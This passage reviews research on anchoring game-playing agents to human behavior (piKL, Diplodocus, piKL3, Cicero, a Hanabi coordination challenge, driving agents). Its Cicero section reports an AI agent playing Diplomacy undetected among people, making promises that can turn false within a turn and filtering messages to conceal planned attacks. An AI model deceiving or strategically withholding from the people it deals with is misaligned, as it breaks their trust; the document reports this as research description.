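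The same approach works as a model of how people interpret words. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) sets up a game in which a speaker chooses an utterance to convey a meaning and a listener guesses that meaning. Both earn a reward if the guess is right, and they use the ordinary meanings of the words as their anchor. For example, "Avery ate some of the cookies" is literally true if Avery ate them all, so the anchor allows "some" to include "all". After planning with piKL-hedge, the listener takes "some" to mean "not all", as people usually do, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

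Across four sets of human judgments about what a speaker was referring to, the model's predictions correlated at 0.960 with people's answers, compared with 0.951 for the standard model, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other in turns. The difference is small, and the researchers chose the best settings for each model. But the result is relevant to language drift because the agents depart from literal meaning in much the same way as people do. In the picture games of 2020, by contrast, agents gave "Mike has a hat" an extra meaning that only they understood.

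### Quantal response equilibrium and AlphaStar

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL-hedge converges to a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes, and they all take each other's mistakes into account. The probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it loses, so equally bad mistakes are equally likely. piKL replaces that assumption with data on what people tend to do, since people may often make one of two equally bad moves and never make the other.

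Jacob and colleagues illustrated the uniform case with Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three fields and try to win the most fields. Raising λ made the players spread their choices more evenly and become easier to exploit.

Penalties for departing from an imitation policy also predate piKL. AlphaStar, which reached expert human level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, began as an imitation policy and then trained by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from that policy. Its developers used the penalty to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". Its opponents didn't need to understand its play, so the human data served as a source of strategies worth trying. piKL instead uses the penalty to make the agent's behavior resemble that of people.

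### Diplomacy

Jacob, Wu and colleagues built a Diplomacy agent that works much like SearchBot. On each turn, it takes up to 30 of the most likely moves for each player from an imitation policy, and a value network estimates the value of the positions they would lead to. It then runs 512 rounds of piKL-hedge, which penalizes departures from the imitation policy. The penalty applies to all seven players, so it also affects what the agent expects the others to do.

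The researchers measured how often each agent predicted the orders people gave in 226 games. They also measured how well one copy of the agent scored over 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. The table shows these scores, and 14.3 percent again means equal strength.

| Agent | Score against six imitation policies |
|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
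| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Hedge (no penalty) | 46.5% |
| Regret matching (no penalty) | 46.2% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored an estimated 1.4 times as much. With a lighter penalty, λ = 0.001, it outscored both searches without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 percent more accurately than they did. A likely reason is that a search without a penalty models the other players as finding the best reply even when people would rarely play it, so the agent plans for the wrong moves.

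Search did not clearly improve on the imitation policy's predictions of human play, as it had in chess and Go. The agent with λ = 0.1 predicted people best but was much weaker than the agent with λ = 0.001, which played less like people.

The advantage over unpenalized search was smaller against more varied opponents. The researchers filled all seven seats at random from eight agents, including DipNet, SearchBot and their own regret matching agent. The piKL agent with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9 percent and the regret matching agent averaged 31.3 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. With λ = 0.1, the piKL agent averaged only 15.6 percent.

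The agents trained by self-play predicted people poorly. DORA gave the human order only 29.1 percent of the time, and DNVI-NPU managed 37.8 percent.

But DNVI-NPU had scored up to 36.3 percent against six SearchBots, while the piKL agent with λ = 0.001 scored 20.3 percent even with SearchBot's more compute-intensive search settings. These results come from separate experiments with different networks, so the comparison is rough. piKL looked only one turn ahead, and its value network estimated how games would go if ordinary human players finished them. Self-play training had improved DNVI-NPU's value network but made its play less human. In 2022, researchers combined the two approaches by applying piKL's penalty during self-play.

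### Hanabi

Hanabi tests more directly whether planning destroys conventions, because its players depend on them heavily. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena and added the penalty to SPARTA, an existing search method for cooperative games. On its turn, a SPARTA player samples hands it might be holding and simulates the rest of the game after each possible action, with everyone following a fixed policy. It normally plays the action with the highest average score. With the penalty, it chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where the imitation policy is both the anchor τ and the fixed policy in the simulations.

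The table's second column shows how often the agent's most likely action matched the human player's. The scores in the last two columns are averages over 4,000 games between two copies of the agent. In the third column both players sample their actions from their policies, and in the fourth they always take the most likely action.

| Agent | Human actions predicted | Score, random draws | Score, most likely action |
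|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| Search without a penalty | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |

At λ = 10 the agent predicted people at least as well as the imitation policy did, and with randomly drawn moves it scored 15.23, up from the imitation policy's 8.81. The last column, where the score rose from 19.72 to 21.98, gives a fairer idea of the improvement, since much of the imitation policy's trouble comes from occasionally drawing a terrible move. In its games, the agent mostly kept to human signaling conventions and avoided many of the imitation policy's mistakes, especially the ones that lose the last life. Losing the game forfeits so many points that even a strong penalty for departing from human play cannot outweigh the difference.

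Search without a penalty predicted only a quarter of human actions. It also scored lower when both players searched than when one searched and the other followed the imitation policy (20.23 against 20.56 with random draws). Each searching player assumes that its partner follows the imitation policy, which is false when both search freely. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, two searching players scored higher than one (23.11 against 21.16). The penalty kept each player close enough to the imitation policy for the other's assumption to remain roughly correct. A shared anchor can therefore help agents coordinate even when no person is playing.

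### Human opponents and human data

Jacob and colleagues did not test any of these agents against people. They judged how human-like the agents were by how well they predicted people's moves in recorded games, and how strong they were by their results against other programs. An agent could do well on both measures and still be a poor ally if it predicted most of a person's moves correctly but missed the few that matter most for cooperation, such as a signal of support.

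The anchor also represents an average player, which caused a problem in Hanabi because a real partner sometimes makes moves that the imitation policy never would. The original SPARTA rules out any hand that would have led the partner to act differently, so one unexpected move could leave it with no possible hands. The researchers avoided this by training a separate network to guess the player's hand, but the agent still could not learn its partner's habits.

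Finally, piKL requires a good imitation policy, which requires many records of human play. Chess had millions of games on a public server for each level of skill, and Hanabi had hundreds of thousands on a single website. Diplomacy had fewer, so to get more out of the data, the researchers randomly shuffled the names of the seven countries each time they used a position for training. For most tasks in which people might want to cooperate with an agent, nobody has collected records on this scale.

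## 2022: training with the penalty, and tests against people

In 2022, researchers at Meta and several universities added piKL's penalty to self-play training, so that an agent's networks could learn from strong games that stayed close to human play. They then tested Diplodocus in Diplomacy without messages, piKL3 in Hanabi, and Cicero in Diplomacy with messages, all with human players.

### A range of values for λ

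A single λ cannot describe both strong and weak players. Suppose people choose a bad move 10 percent of the time, and that move is worth 0.3 less than the usual one. At λ = 0.01, piKL predicts that a player will make this mistake about once in 100 trillion turns. At λ = 0.1, it predicts the mistake about once in 180 turns, which is more realistic, but it also predicts that players will overlook good moves. In the earlier example with two moves worth 0.2 and 0.3, a player with λ = 0.1 chooses the better but less common move only 23 percent of the time.

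Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value of λ with a probability distribution over several values, and called the method DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda piKL". Each λ stands for a type of player, ranging from people who play much as the anchor policy predicts (high λ) to people who look harder for the best move (low λ). In every round of planning, each player draws a λ and uses piKL-hedge's formula to choose an action. If 0.01 and 0.1 are equally likely, the agent predicts the mistake about once in 360 turns and the better uncommon move 62 percent of the time.

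While computing the equilibrium, the agent also draws its own λ at random, because the other players cannot know which type it is. It then plays a policy with a low λ. In the main tests the four types were 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely, and the agent played with 0.0001. At that value, a move that people choose a thousand times less often than the usual one needs to be worth only 0.0007 more. The agent therefore expects fairly human behavior from the others and chooses its own moves almost purely by their score against that behavior. All the values were higher on the first turn, which made the agent's openings more varied and more human.

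piKL already had two extremes, pure imitation and planning without a penalty. Setting λ separately for the agent and the other players adds a third. If λ is very large for the others and zero for the agent, the agent plays a best response to the imitation policy.

### The penalty inside self-play

RL-DiL-piKL uses DORA's training loop but computes the equilibrium differently. On each turn of a training game, the agent runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL over the candidate moves. Its value and proposal networks learn from the results as DORA's do, but they start from human play. The anchor policy, trained on about 46,000 human games, stays fixed throughout.

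A new habit therefore incurs the same penalty at the end of training as at the start, whereas DNVI's copies could adopt one together without a penalty. A habit that brings no real advantage is unlikely to spread. The players in a training game also choose their moves with randomly drawn values of λ, so the value network is trained on positions that arise when some players act much like the anchor and others play for the best result.

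Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions. Diplodocus-High used the types 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1. During training they measured each agent's score against six copies of a human-like search agent, and how often its policy predicted the human move in about 630 games that the imitation policy had not seen. Diplodocus-High's score rose substantially while its predictions stayed accurate. DORA and DNVI, which trained without a penalty, did far worse on both measures and moved further from human play as training continued. All the agents in this comparison used the same search settings, so the difference came from training.

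In the test with a varied group of human-like agents, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29 percent and Diplodocus-High 28 percent, compared with 20 percent for DNVI-NPU and 15 percent for DNVI. This is the best evidence that the penalty helps, though the test somewhat favored Diplodocus because five of the eight agents in the group also planned with DiL-piKL.

The penalty had little effect unless it was also used in training. When Bakhtin and colleagues replaced ordinary hedge with DiL-piKL during play, scores hardly changed for networks trained only on human games but rose substantially for networks trained with RL-DiL-piKL.

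### The Diplodocus tournament

Agents that do well against models of people may still do badly with people, so Bakhtin and colleagues organized 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew one of the seven was a machine but not which one. They had five minutes per turn, and the organizers paid them by the hour so they had no reason to collude for a better result.

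Four agents played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and BRBot. BRBot is an approximate best response to the imitation policy, trained by maximizing its score in games where the other six players followed that policy. The table shows each agent's average score with its standard error, and its rank among the 43 players (people and agents) who played at least five games. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country each player was assigned.

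| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group, but caution that the margins of error are too large to show that it beats the best human players or is better than BRBot. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly 6 points. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so too early by mistake, and the agents had trained for a different distribution of endings.

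DORA's poor result is much clearer, but it does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because DORA also differed from Diplodocus in its starting point and planning method. DNVI and DNVI-NPU, which began from human play and then trained by self-play without a penalty, were not in the tournament. BRBot also began from human play and had no penalty on its own moves, but it trained against a fixed model of people rather than copies of itself.

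The three experts who reviewed DORA's games also judged the other agents, without knowing which was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Diplodocus-High sometimes kept proposing the same alliance to a player who was attacking it. Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which could undo its good work before it brought any benefit. One reviewer thought BRBot signaled friendship to everybody at once, which made its signals uninformative.

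BRBot's habit makes sense because its training partners all followed a fixed model, which never learned to ignore an empty signal. The 2017 negotiation agents had exploited a fixed partner in much the same way. Bakhtin and colleagues give two further reasons to expect DiL-piKL to do better than a best response: people are less likely than the imitation policy to play very bad moves, and planning with several types of player reduces the risk of overfitting to one model.

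### piKL3: three steps in Hanabi

A best response to an imitation policy is the usual way to train a cooperative partner from human data. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, set out to improve on it in two-player Hanabi. They started with an imitation policy trained on Board Game Arena records, which averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself. Their method, piKL3, uses the penalty three times:

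1. **A better model of people.** Two players search for good moves under the piKL penalty, each with its own λ of roughly 1, 2, 5 or 10. A new network learns to imitate the resulting 250,000 games, and its input includes the player's approximate λ, so one network can represent players of different strength. It averages 21.81 points with itself when set to λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1. The anchor is always the original imitation policy.
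2. **A partner for that model.** An agent learns by reinforcement learning to play with the improved model, whose λ changes from game to game. When the agent compares moves, it adds 0.1 times the logarithm of the human probability to each move's expected score.
3. **Search during play.** Before each move, the agent simulates how the game might continue, and chooses under a penalty for departing from the policy learned in step 2. Here λ is 2.

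The two agents' values of λ have very different effects. In step 2, a move that people choose a tenth as often as another needs an advantage of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points, so the penalty mainly decides close cases. In step 3, a move to which the trained policy gives a tenth of the probability needs an advantage of about 4.6 points. The search therefore overrides the policy mostly to prevent disasters, such as losing the last life. Hu and colleagues added the search because people create situations that never came up in training, where a network's choices can be arbitrarily bad.

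The third step also differs from the other two by anchoring the agent to its own trained policy, which is human-like only because of step 2.

### Hanabi with strangers and experts

In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response to the original imitation policy, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The partners appeared in random order under random usernames, and players could not chat with them. The table shows the average scores, where a team that lost all three lives scored zero.

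| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The remaining two of the 56 were newcomers. Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents did better than the human experts at playing with strangers. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because piKL3's lead of 2.64 points over the human experts is only about 1.4 times its standard error if one treats the scores as independent. The difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error.

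The last row shows how much shared conventions help. Experts who had never played together averaged over 23 points, because their community has settled on a few well-known systems that they recognize quickly. Neither agent came close to that score with the same experts. The agents' training games came from a site with a more mixed group of players, and the experts mostly play elsewhere, so a model of the average player did not predict their conventions well. Beginners and intermediate players did better with the agents than with the human experts.

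Hu and colleagues expected piKL3's advantages to show more clearly with strong partners. In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents for every point. With piKL3 they averaged 22.23 points over 113 games and reached a perfect 25 in 31.9 percent. With the plain best response they averaged 21.21 points over 111 games and reached a perfect score in 22.5 percent. The differences are suggestive but not statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games).

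Much of piKL3's ability to play with people evidently comes from the human games, which the plain best response also used. Both agents score around 23 points with an imitation policy, while methods that train without human data score about 16 with a similar one. This comparison favors the plain best response, which trained with exactly that kind of partner. The gain of about 7 points is much larger than the 1 point or so that the penalty and the search together added in games with real experts. Hu and colleagues did not have the budget to test the three steps separately, so nobody knows how much of that point each contributed.

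### Cicero's messages

Players in ordinary Diplomacy negotiate in private before every turn, so an agent that cannot talk to them is at a severe disadvantage. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines a language model that writes messages with a planning system that chooses moves.

Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters and first learned from text on the internet. The researchers then trained it on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the state of the board, the recent orders and the writer's rating. During play, Cicero sets the rating to the highest level so that the model imitates the better players.

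Imitation alone would produce plausible messages that served no plan. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained the model to write messages for a given *intent*, meaning a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. Records of human games do not include intents, and players' final orders are an unreliable substitute because a player may have lied in the message or changed plans after sending it.

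To label the training messages, the researchers trained another model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out the 5 percent of turns where a player's messages seemed most likely to have been deceptive. For each message, they used this model to predict what the two players would do if the conversation ended at that point, adding a short made-up exchange in which both sides confirmed their orders. In a test on 194 messages labeled by hand, the predicted moves included the ones the message talked about 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler version of the model.

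During a game, the planning system supplies the intent, which consists of the move Cicero currently plans to play and a move for the recipient. Cicero picks the recipient move that is best for Cicero itself from those that are likely given its predictions and that a person might plausibly discuss. If the plan has a neighbor supporting Cicero's army into Bulgaria, the model writes something like a request for that support.

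Two Diplomacy experts on the team rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations. Of the messages from a version that saw only the conversation, 62 percent fit the state of the game and 76 percent fit the agent's plan. For a version that also received information about the board and the intents, the figures were 87 and 93 percent. The experts judged 37 percent of this second version's messages notably good, compared with 21 percent of the first's.

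### Where piKL enters

Cicero needs to predict what each player will do after a conversation. An imitation policy that reads the messages can make these predictions, but it is easy to fool. In one example, the policy gave England a 94 percent chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead, although England had not agreed to anything, and the policy switched to an 85 percent chance of Belgium. People rarely write such thanks in human games unless there is an agreement, so the policy had learned to associate such messages with real agreements.

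Cicero plans with DiL-piKL, using the imitation policy as the anchor. A message can change which move Cicero expects from a player, but only as far as that move also makes sense for the player. If a promised move would badly hurt the player who promised it, the reward term lowers that move's probability, without Cicero trying to label the message as a lie.

Private conversations complicate this, because France cannot react to a plan that only Italy and Austria have discussed. Cicero therefore runs the planning separately for itself and each of the other six players, with an anchor based on the messages those two have exchanged. It combines the six predictions and chooses the move a with the highest value of

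u(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u(a) is the expected score against the predicted moves and τ(a) is the probability that the imitation policy gives to a after reading the conversation. When two moves have nearly equal scores, Cicero prefers the one that fits what it has been saying. The values of λ it assumes for the other players run from 0.001 to 0.3.

piKL also shaped the value network during self-play. Simulating conversations in millions of training games would have been far too expensive, so the copies of the agent played without messages. To make up for this, the anchor predicted the moves of all seven players jointly. People who have talked to each other make matching moves, such as an attack and the support for it, and a joint anchor learns these patterns from human records even though it never reads a message.

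Against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, an agent with this value network scored 55 percent, while one with the value network from RL-DiL-piKL, which treats the players as independent, scored 47 percent. Against agents that chose their moves independently, the joint version scored 22 percent and the RL-DiL-piKL version scored 26 percent. The best anchor therefore depends on how the people being modeled coordinate.

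### Filtering the messages

The language model still contradicted earlier messages, referred to moves that had never happened and sometimes wrote text that did not match Cicero's intent. Cicero therefore generated several candidate messages and discarded the bad ones in stages.

The first filter used 16 classifiers to detect nonsense. The researchers trained them to distinguish human messages from corrupted ones, for example messages with place names swapped or with half the words replaced by a weaker model. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53 percent of the messages. Another filter checked whether a message made the order-prediction model assign a much lower probability to Cicero's intended move. In a small test, it caught 65 percent of the contradictions but also rejected 24 percent of the other messages.

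The last important filter targeted messages that were accurate but unwise, such as telling a neighbor about an attack on them. Cicero estimated how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's moves and, as a result, its own score. If the estimated scores differed enough, it dropped the three worst messages. In 62 percent of comparisons, Diplomacy experts preferred the message that passed this filter to the one that failed it.

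These rules make Cicero honest in a limited sense. It bases its messages on the move it intends to play when it writes them, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as largely honest and helpful to the other player. But Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version, so a promise that was sincere early in the turn can be false by the end. The last filter also makes Cicero more likely to keep quiet about an attack.

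### Forty games

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. The players had five minutes for each round of negotiation. They did not know that one of the other players was a machine until the researchers told them after the study. One player mentioned being suspicious in a chat after a game, but nobody identified Cicero during play.

Cicero averaged 25.8 percent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4. The more useful comparison is with the 14.3 percent of an average player, because the other six players in each game share whatever Cicero does not win, so a higher score for Cicero lowers theirs. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, behind a person who averaged 35 percent over 11 games. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's errors did not give it away because the fast format put players under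 time pressure and people make similar mistakes.

One measure of its cooperation counts how many times per game a player supported another player's move, or received such support, and the supported player then made that move. Each success requires the two sides to have understood each other and kept to the plan. The researchers also worked out what other versions would have ordered in the same positions.

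| Source of the orders | Coordinated support moves per game |
|---|---|
| Human players in the same games | 3.5 |
| Cicero | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's messages | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages | 1.6 |

Talking during the turn improved Cicero's coordination, but people still coordinated about a third more often than it did. Diplodocus-High would have ordered slightly more supports for other players than Cicero (7.4 versus 6.9 per game), but fewer of them matched what the other player did. Cicero won more than its opponents while cooperating less precisely, which suggests that good tactics explain part of its success. All of these figures come from the team that built Cicero.

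### What the anchor added and what the messages added

Bakhtin and colleagues also removed parts of Cicero and ran simulated games, 280 for each pairing. In each game, one copy of the changed agent played against six copies of either the full Cicero or an imitation agent, which talks and moves like the players in the human records.

| One copy of | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
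|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value network trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero without any use of messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Messages made the largest difference against imitation agents. A Cicero that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4 percent against them, and removing the intents or the nonsense filters did not lower its score. Friendly players in the human records exchange many messages, and the imitation agents had learned to respond to the number of messages rather than their content. In games among six Ciceros, extra messages made almost no difference, and removing the self-play value network hurt performance more than removing conversation altogether.

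None of these versions trained by self-play without an anchor, so Cicero's results do not show what the penalty contributed. The evidence for its effect comes from Diplomacy without messages, where unanchored self-play moved away from human play and the anchored Diplodocus did not. In Cicero, the anchor helped keep the moves compatible with human players and limited how far a message could mislead the planning.

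Cicero's English stayed readable because of how its message model was trained, not because of the anchor. The model learned only from text that people had written, and no reward ever changed its parameters, so it avoided the reward pressure that causes language drift. Planning could choose what a message was about and filters could reject it, much as the reranker of 2020 chose among the sentences of a frozen captioner.

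## 2019 to 2026: how much human data is needed

Diplodocus, piKL3 and Cicero each learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of human games, but researchers disagree about how much human data an agent needs. Some train agents with a model of people built from as much data as they can collect. Others argue that a small sample is enough to show an agent which convention to join, or that an agent can become a good partner without seeing any human play. They disagree partly because human data can serve two purposes. It can teach an agent to play well, and it can show the agent which of several good ways of playing its partners use. The second purpose may need far less data.

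### Selecting a convention from a small sample

A driver who arrives in a new country can learn which side of the road to keep to by watching three cars go by, though not how to drive. Lerer and Peysakhovich based their training method, observationally augmented self-play, on this idea. It assumes that the group the agent will join already follows some equilibrium. A game has far fewer equilibria than possible policies, so a few observed actions can rule out most of them. In a very simple game, the agent could list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the observations most probable. Larger games have too many to list, so the method steers self-play toward the right one.

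Forcing the agent to copy the observed actions can backfire. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's example, five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who made the same choice. All choosing A and all choosing B are both equilibria. Forcing one agent to choose A creates a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B.

Their mathematical analysis avoids this by using the observations only at the start of training. Two players start with random policies, replace them with the observed actions wherever there are any, and then take turns switching to a best response. The theorem covers games in which a player who moves closer to a convention gives the partner a reason to move closer too. Every starting point that would have led to the group's convention still does after the replacement, and with the right observation, some others do too.

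A neural network has no separate entry for each situation that a researcher could overwrite, so in the experiments the observations act throughout training. Each agent maximizes

J(π) + λ Σ ln π(a | s),

where J(π) is its expected reward with its training partners and the sum runs over the observed situations s and the actions a taken in them. The second term is ordinary imitation learning, which the 2017 negotiation agents also received between their reward updates. A constant λ could in theory create new equilibria, as in the game with five agents, and shrinking it to zero over time would prevent this. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept it at 1 and the policies still fit the groups' conventions.

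They tested the method in their traffic game, in a game that combines navigation with communication, and in a Stag Hunt, where agents must take a risk to achieve a joint goal. The samples of observed behavior were too small to train a good imitation policy, and self-play alone could settle on the wrong convention. Combining the two made the agent much more likely to follow the group's convention. In the traffic game, a few observations of each driver brought the new agent's reward close to that of an agent trained with the group. In the Stag Hunt, the method found a convention that self-play alone very rarely reached.

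The groups in these experiments were trained agents that followed one stable convention, which is a favorable case. Hu and colleagues, in their work on piKL3, doubt that the method can represent partners of different skill levels when the data come from many players. A mixed sample also weakens the original argument, because it may not fit any single equilibrium.

### Driving

Traffic comes closer than most human activities to having one shared convention. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the penalty for departing from human behavior, already used in board and card games, to simulated driving and found that it made the agents more compatible with human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues' 2026 system, with its "pinch of human data", continues this approach. GigaFlow is the main evidence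 against needing human data, since it learned to drive by self-play with varied rewards and no human driving data.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Many driving conventions are written down, so a designer can reward an agent for keeping to the correct side or stopping at a red light without recording human drivers. The reward then supplies the information about people. Recordings are more useful for unwritten habits, such as how large a gap a merging driver expects others to leave, because these are harder to put into a reward. Written rules help much less when an agent must learn to cooperate through language or Hanabi hints, because they contain few of the conventions it needs.

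### Models of people and varied partners

The most direct way to use a large record of human behavior is to train an agent against a model of it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) did this in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together in a shared kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did badly with people. The alternative was to train an agent as the best response to a policy that imitates people, a method that piKL3 was later designed to improve on.

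A best response to a model of human behavior can pick up habits that work only on that model, as BRBot apparently did in Diplomacy. Hu and colleagues add that odd moves like these may confuse a real partner, who might even give up on the task.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse and others, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, which replaces the model of people with a population of artificial partners. Researchers first train many pairs of agents by self-play from different random starts and save copies of each agent at several stages of training. A new agent then learns a best response to all the saved copies. Partners from different runs have different conventions, and partners from early in training make more mistakes, so the new agent can't rely on one partner's conventions. Whether this prepares it for people depends on whether some of these partners behave like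 people.

### The Hanabi challenge of 2025

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these approaches in Hanabi. The test partners are four agents built to play like people, called human proxies, because people's time is expensive and their games are hard to repeat.

The proxies come from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. Its players use a published collection of techniques known as the H-Group conventions, which they combine in different ways depending on their skill. Dizdarević and colleagues trained imitation policies on these games and then improved them by self-play, minimizing

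(1 − λ) L + λ D(imitation‖proxy),

where L is the usual self-play loss. The penalty has the anchor first, as in the 2026 driving agents.

Self-play with the penalty made the policies much more reliable. When playing with copies of themselves, the original imitation policies lost all three lives, and so scored zero, in 11 and 18 percent of two-player games and in 66 and 76 percent of three-player games. The proxies lost all their lives in at most 0.34 percent of games. They became slightly worse at predicting people. One two-player proxy lost 3 percentage points of accuracy and the other lost 8, leaving both at 63 percent. When Dizdarević and colleagues started self-play from an imitation policy without the penalty, the agents were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

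Entrants may train on 3,079 of the human games, about 2 percent of the total. They must register their experiment in advance and then get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The proxies stay on the organizers' server so that nobody can train against them. The table gives the average scores of the organizers' own entries, followed by two reference scores obtained with all the data.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
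|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to an imitation policy | open games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | open games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | none | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 14.38 |
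| Imitation policy | open games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to an imitation policy* | *all games* | *22.59* | *18.80* |
| *The proxies themselves* | *all games* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

In two-player games, off-belief learning, which trains without human data, beat every method that used the open games. Training a best response on the full collection of 101,096 games did better still, though this comparison somewhat favors the full collection because the proxies were built from the same games. Increasing the data from 1,858 games to 101,096 raised the best-response method's score by about 3 points with two players, and increasing it from 1,221 to 46,525 raised the score by about 7 points with three. The entries also differ in network design and training time, and none combines off-belief learning with the open games.

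Of the entries, self-play with a KL penalty most resembles observationally augmented self-play, since it also pulls self-play toward a small sample. With two players it scored 12.76 points, only slightly more than plain self-play's 10.16, but with three players it did much better than plain self-play. The penalty can only be as useful as its anchor, and an anchor trained on 1,858 games was a poor Hanabi player. Players on hanab.live also mix techniques, so a sample of their games doesn't identify a single equilibrium.

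The imitation policy's own result is the most lopsided in the table. The challenge includes an optional test of how well agents predict human moves, scored by cross-entropy, which is lower when an agent gives more probability to the moves people made. With two players, the small-sample imitation policy scored 0.86 and off-belief learning only 1.33. As a partner, though, the imitation policy averaged 2.12 points to off-belief learning's 21.04. It knew what people usually do but had no sound way of handling unfamiliar positions, and in Hanabi three mistakes cost the whole game. (An agent's ability to predict people, which earlier sections used as a sign of human-like play, is thus weak evidence of how well it will work with them.)

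The fictitious co-play agent trained with 144 partners, saved at four stages of each of 36 self-play runs. In two-player games, it scored about 4 points more than plain self-play but 7 fewer than off-belief learning. Hanabi self-play produces so many private codes that 36 runs may include none that resembles human play. Dizdarević and colleagues trained this agent only once because of the computing required, so their result is a limited test of the approach.

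DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, received no training in Hanabi and chose its moves from a text description of the game state. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions raised its average score in two-player games from 5.43 to 9.91. With three players, the description made almost no difference, and the model narrowly led the entries. Each average comes from only 100 games, so its lead over self-play with a penalty is not meaningful. It is also hard to say how much human data the model used, because it had seen no Hanabi records from the challenge but had learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

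Off-belief learning had earlier averaged about 16 points with an imitation policy trained on Board Game Arena data, 5 fewer than with the proxies. The proxies make far fewer fatal mistakes, and their data come from more expert players, so the higher score is due more to the partners than to the agent. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies in games with people, which they describe as the ultimate validation. Until someone does, a high score in the challenge shows only that an agent works well with a strong model of one community's play.

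### The convention gap

A score with a new partner shows that conventions matched or clashed, but not which ones. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure the use of conventions from game records instead. For each card a player plays, they calculate how likely it was to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare this prediction with what happened:

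convention gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

Here N is the number of plays, pᵢ is the predicted probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. If 30 percent of plays are predicted to fail and only 5 percent do, the gap is +25 percentage points, so the players must have had information beyond the literal content of the hints.

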